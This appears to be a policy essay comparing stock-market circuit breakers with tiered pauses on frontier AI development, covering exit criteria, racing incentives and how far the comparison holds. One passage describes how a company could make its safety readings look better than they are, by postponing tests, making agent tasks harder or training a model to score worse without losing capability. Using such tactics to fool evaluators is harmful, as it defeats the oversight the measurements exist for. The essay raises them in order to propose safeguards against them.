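A Level 1 halt ends after 15 minutes, without anyone having to decide that the danger has passed. Most AI proposals instead end the pause when a condition is met. That suits the problem better, because a dangerous model may be just as dangerous after 90 days. But without a fixed length, the pause might never end, or the company might declare the condition met because it wants to resume.

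An essay from the National University of Singapore criticized an Anthropic report for discussing a pause without exit criteria, calling such a pause "merely a deferral". Pachocki's plan does better because it requires a concrete achievement first, such as a successor to the tools that now monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. But nobody knows how long that successor would take to develop, and Larsen and colleagues pointed out that the plan doesn't say who would judge whether companies have kept to the limits.

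The two kinds of ending could serve different tiers. A mild first tier could end after a fixed time, because a needless pause would do little harm and a premature restart would still leave further tiers in reserve. The top tier could last until an outside evaluator confirmed that safeguards passed a test chosen in advance, with fixed dates for reviewing the test. A company's own description of its safeguards would not be enough, for the reason that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave.

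Regulators could also ease a limit in small steps, because research left unused during a long pause might otherwise produce a sudden jump in ability, as in the illustration. The Commerce Department did something roughly similar in June when it partially restored access to a finished model, starting with named partners.

### Companies that hurry, and companies that hide

Evidence is mixed on whether traders rush to sell as a circuit breaker nears, known as the magnet effect, though the rush seems strongest when the next trigger would close the market for the day. AI companies might also hurry as a pause nears, depending on what the rule would freeze.

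If a rule sets a fixed ceiling on each model's ability, a company gains little by reaching it early, because it can go no further and its rivals will eventually catch up. But if a rule stopped all new training as soon as any company reached a trigger, the leader would keep its lead for the length of the pause, and companies just behind would race to finish their own models before it began. *The Closing Window* would let existing models keep running while restricting new development, so a model finished the day before the restrictions began would remain valuable. Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself.

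The opposite response seems at least as likely. Traders can't easily make the S&P 500 look higher than it is, but an AI company may be able to make its readings look safer. It could postpone a test, give its agents harder tasks, or train a model in a way that raises its loss without making it less capable. Outside evaluators with the right to test at any time would help prevent this. A rule that treated the trigger as reached whenever readings were late or missing would also help, because withholding readings would then cause the pause the company hoped to avoid.

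### Where the comparison breaks down

Market regulators can accept a trigger that takes effect in the middle of a crash because share prices can recover after a halt. AI regulators would have to set theirs well below the level they feared, because researchers do not unlearn how to build a powerful model, and their method can leak or pass to another company even if nobody uses the model. The margin would have to allow for measurement errors and for progress during any delay. A government can still withdraw access to a model and restore it later, as happened in June 2026, but this helps more against misuse by customers than against theft of the model or dangers inside the company that built it.

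A 15-minute trading halt is long enough to collect buy and sell orders, but nobody can make an unsafe AI system safe in that time, and perhaps not in 90 days. US regulators never expected halts to fix whatever had made prices fall, and an AI pause could have similarly modest aims. A pause of a few months could let outsiders test a model, companies repair their security and governments decide whether to impose a longer stop. Supporters would have to say plainly that this is all it can do, or people will judge the first pause a failure when the underlying safety problem remains.

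A pause that some countries or companies ignored could also shift the lead, possibly to the least careful. The NUS essay quotes Anthropic's warning that the incentive to defect quietly is "enormous", because those who continue could take the lead, and that AI training is far easier to conceal than missile silos. It adds that arms control worked by managing how weapons were deployed, without pausing physics research. That favors limits on how companies use finished models, which outsiders can see more easily than research. But a company can use a model to speed up its AI research without releasing it to the public, so limits on visible products would miss the danger that the tiers on research speed are meant to catch.

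Partial coverage might still be worthwhile at the lower tiers. If the leading companies are well ahead, they lose little of that lead by waiting two weeks, and they can practice measuring, stopping and restarting. A long pause at the top tier would need much wider agreement, because outsiders would have time to catch up. Stock markets offer no guidance on how such a tier would work, because neither the United States nor South Korea has ever used its top tier.
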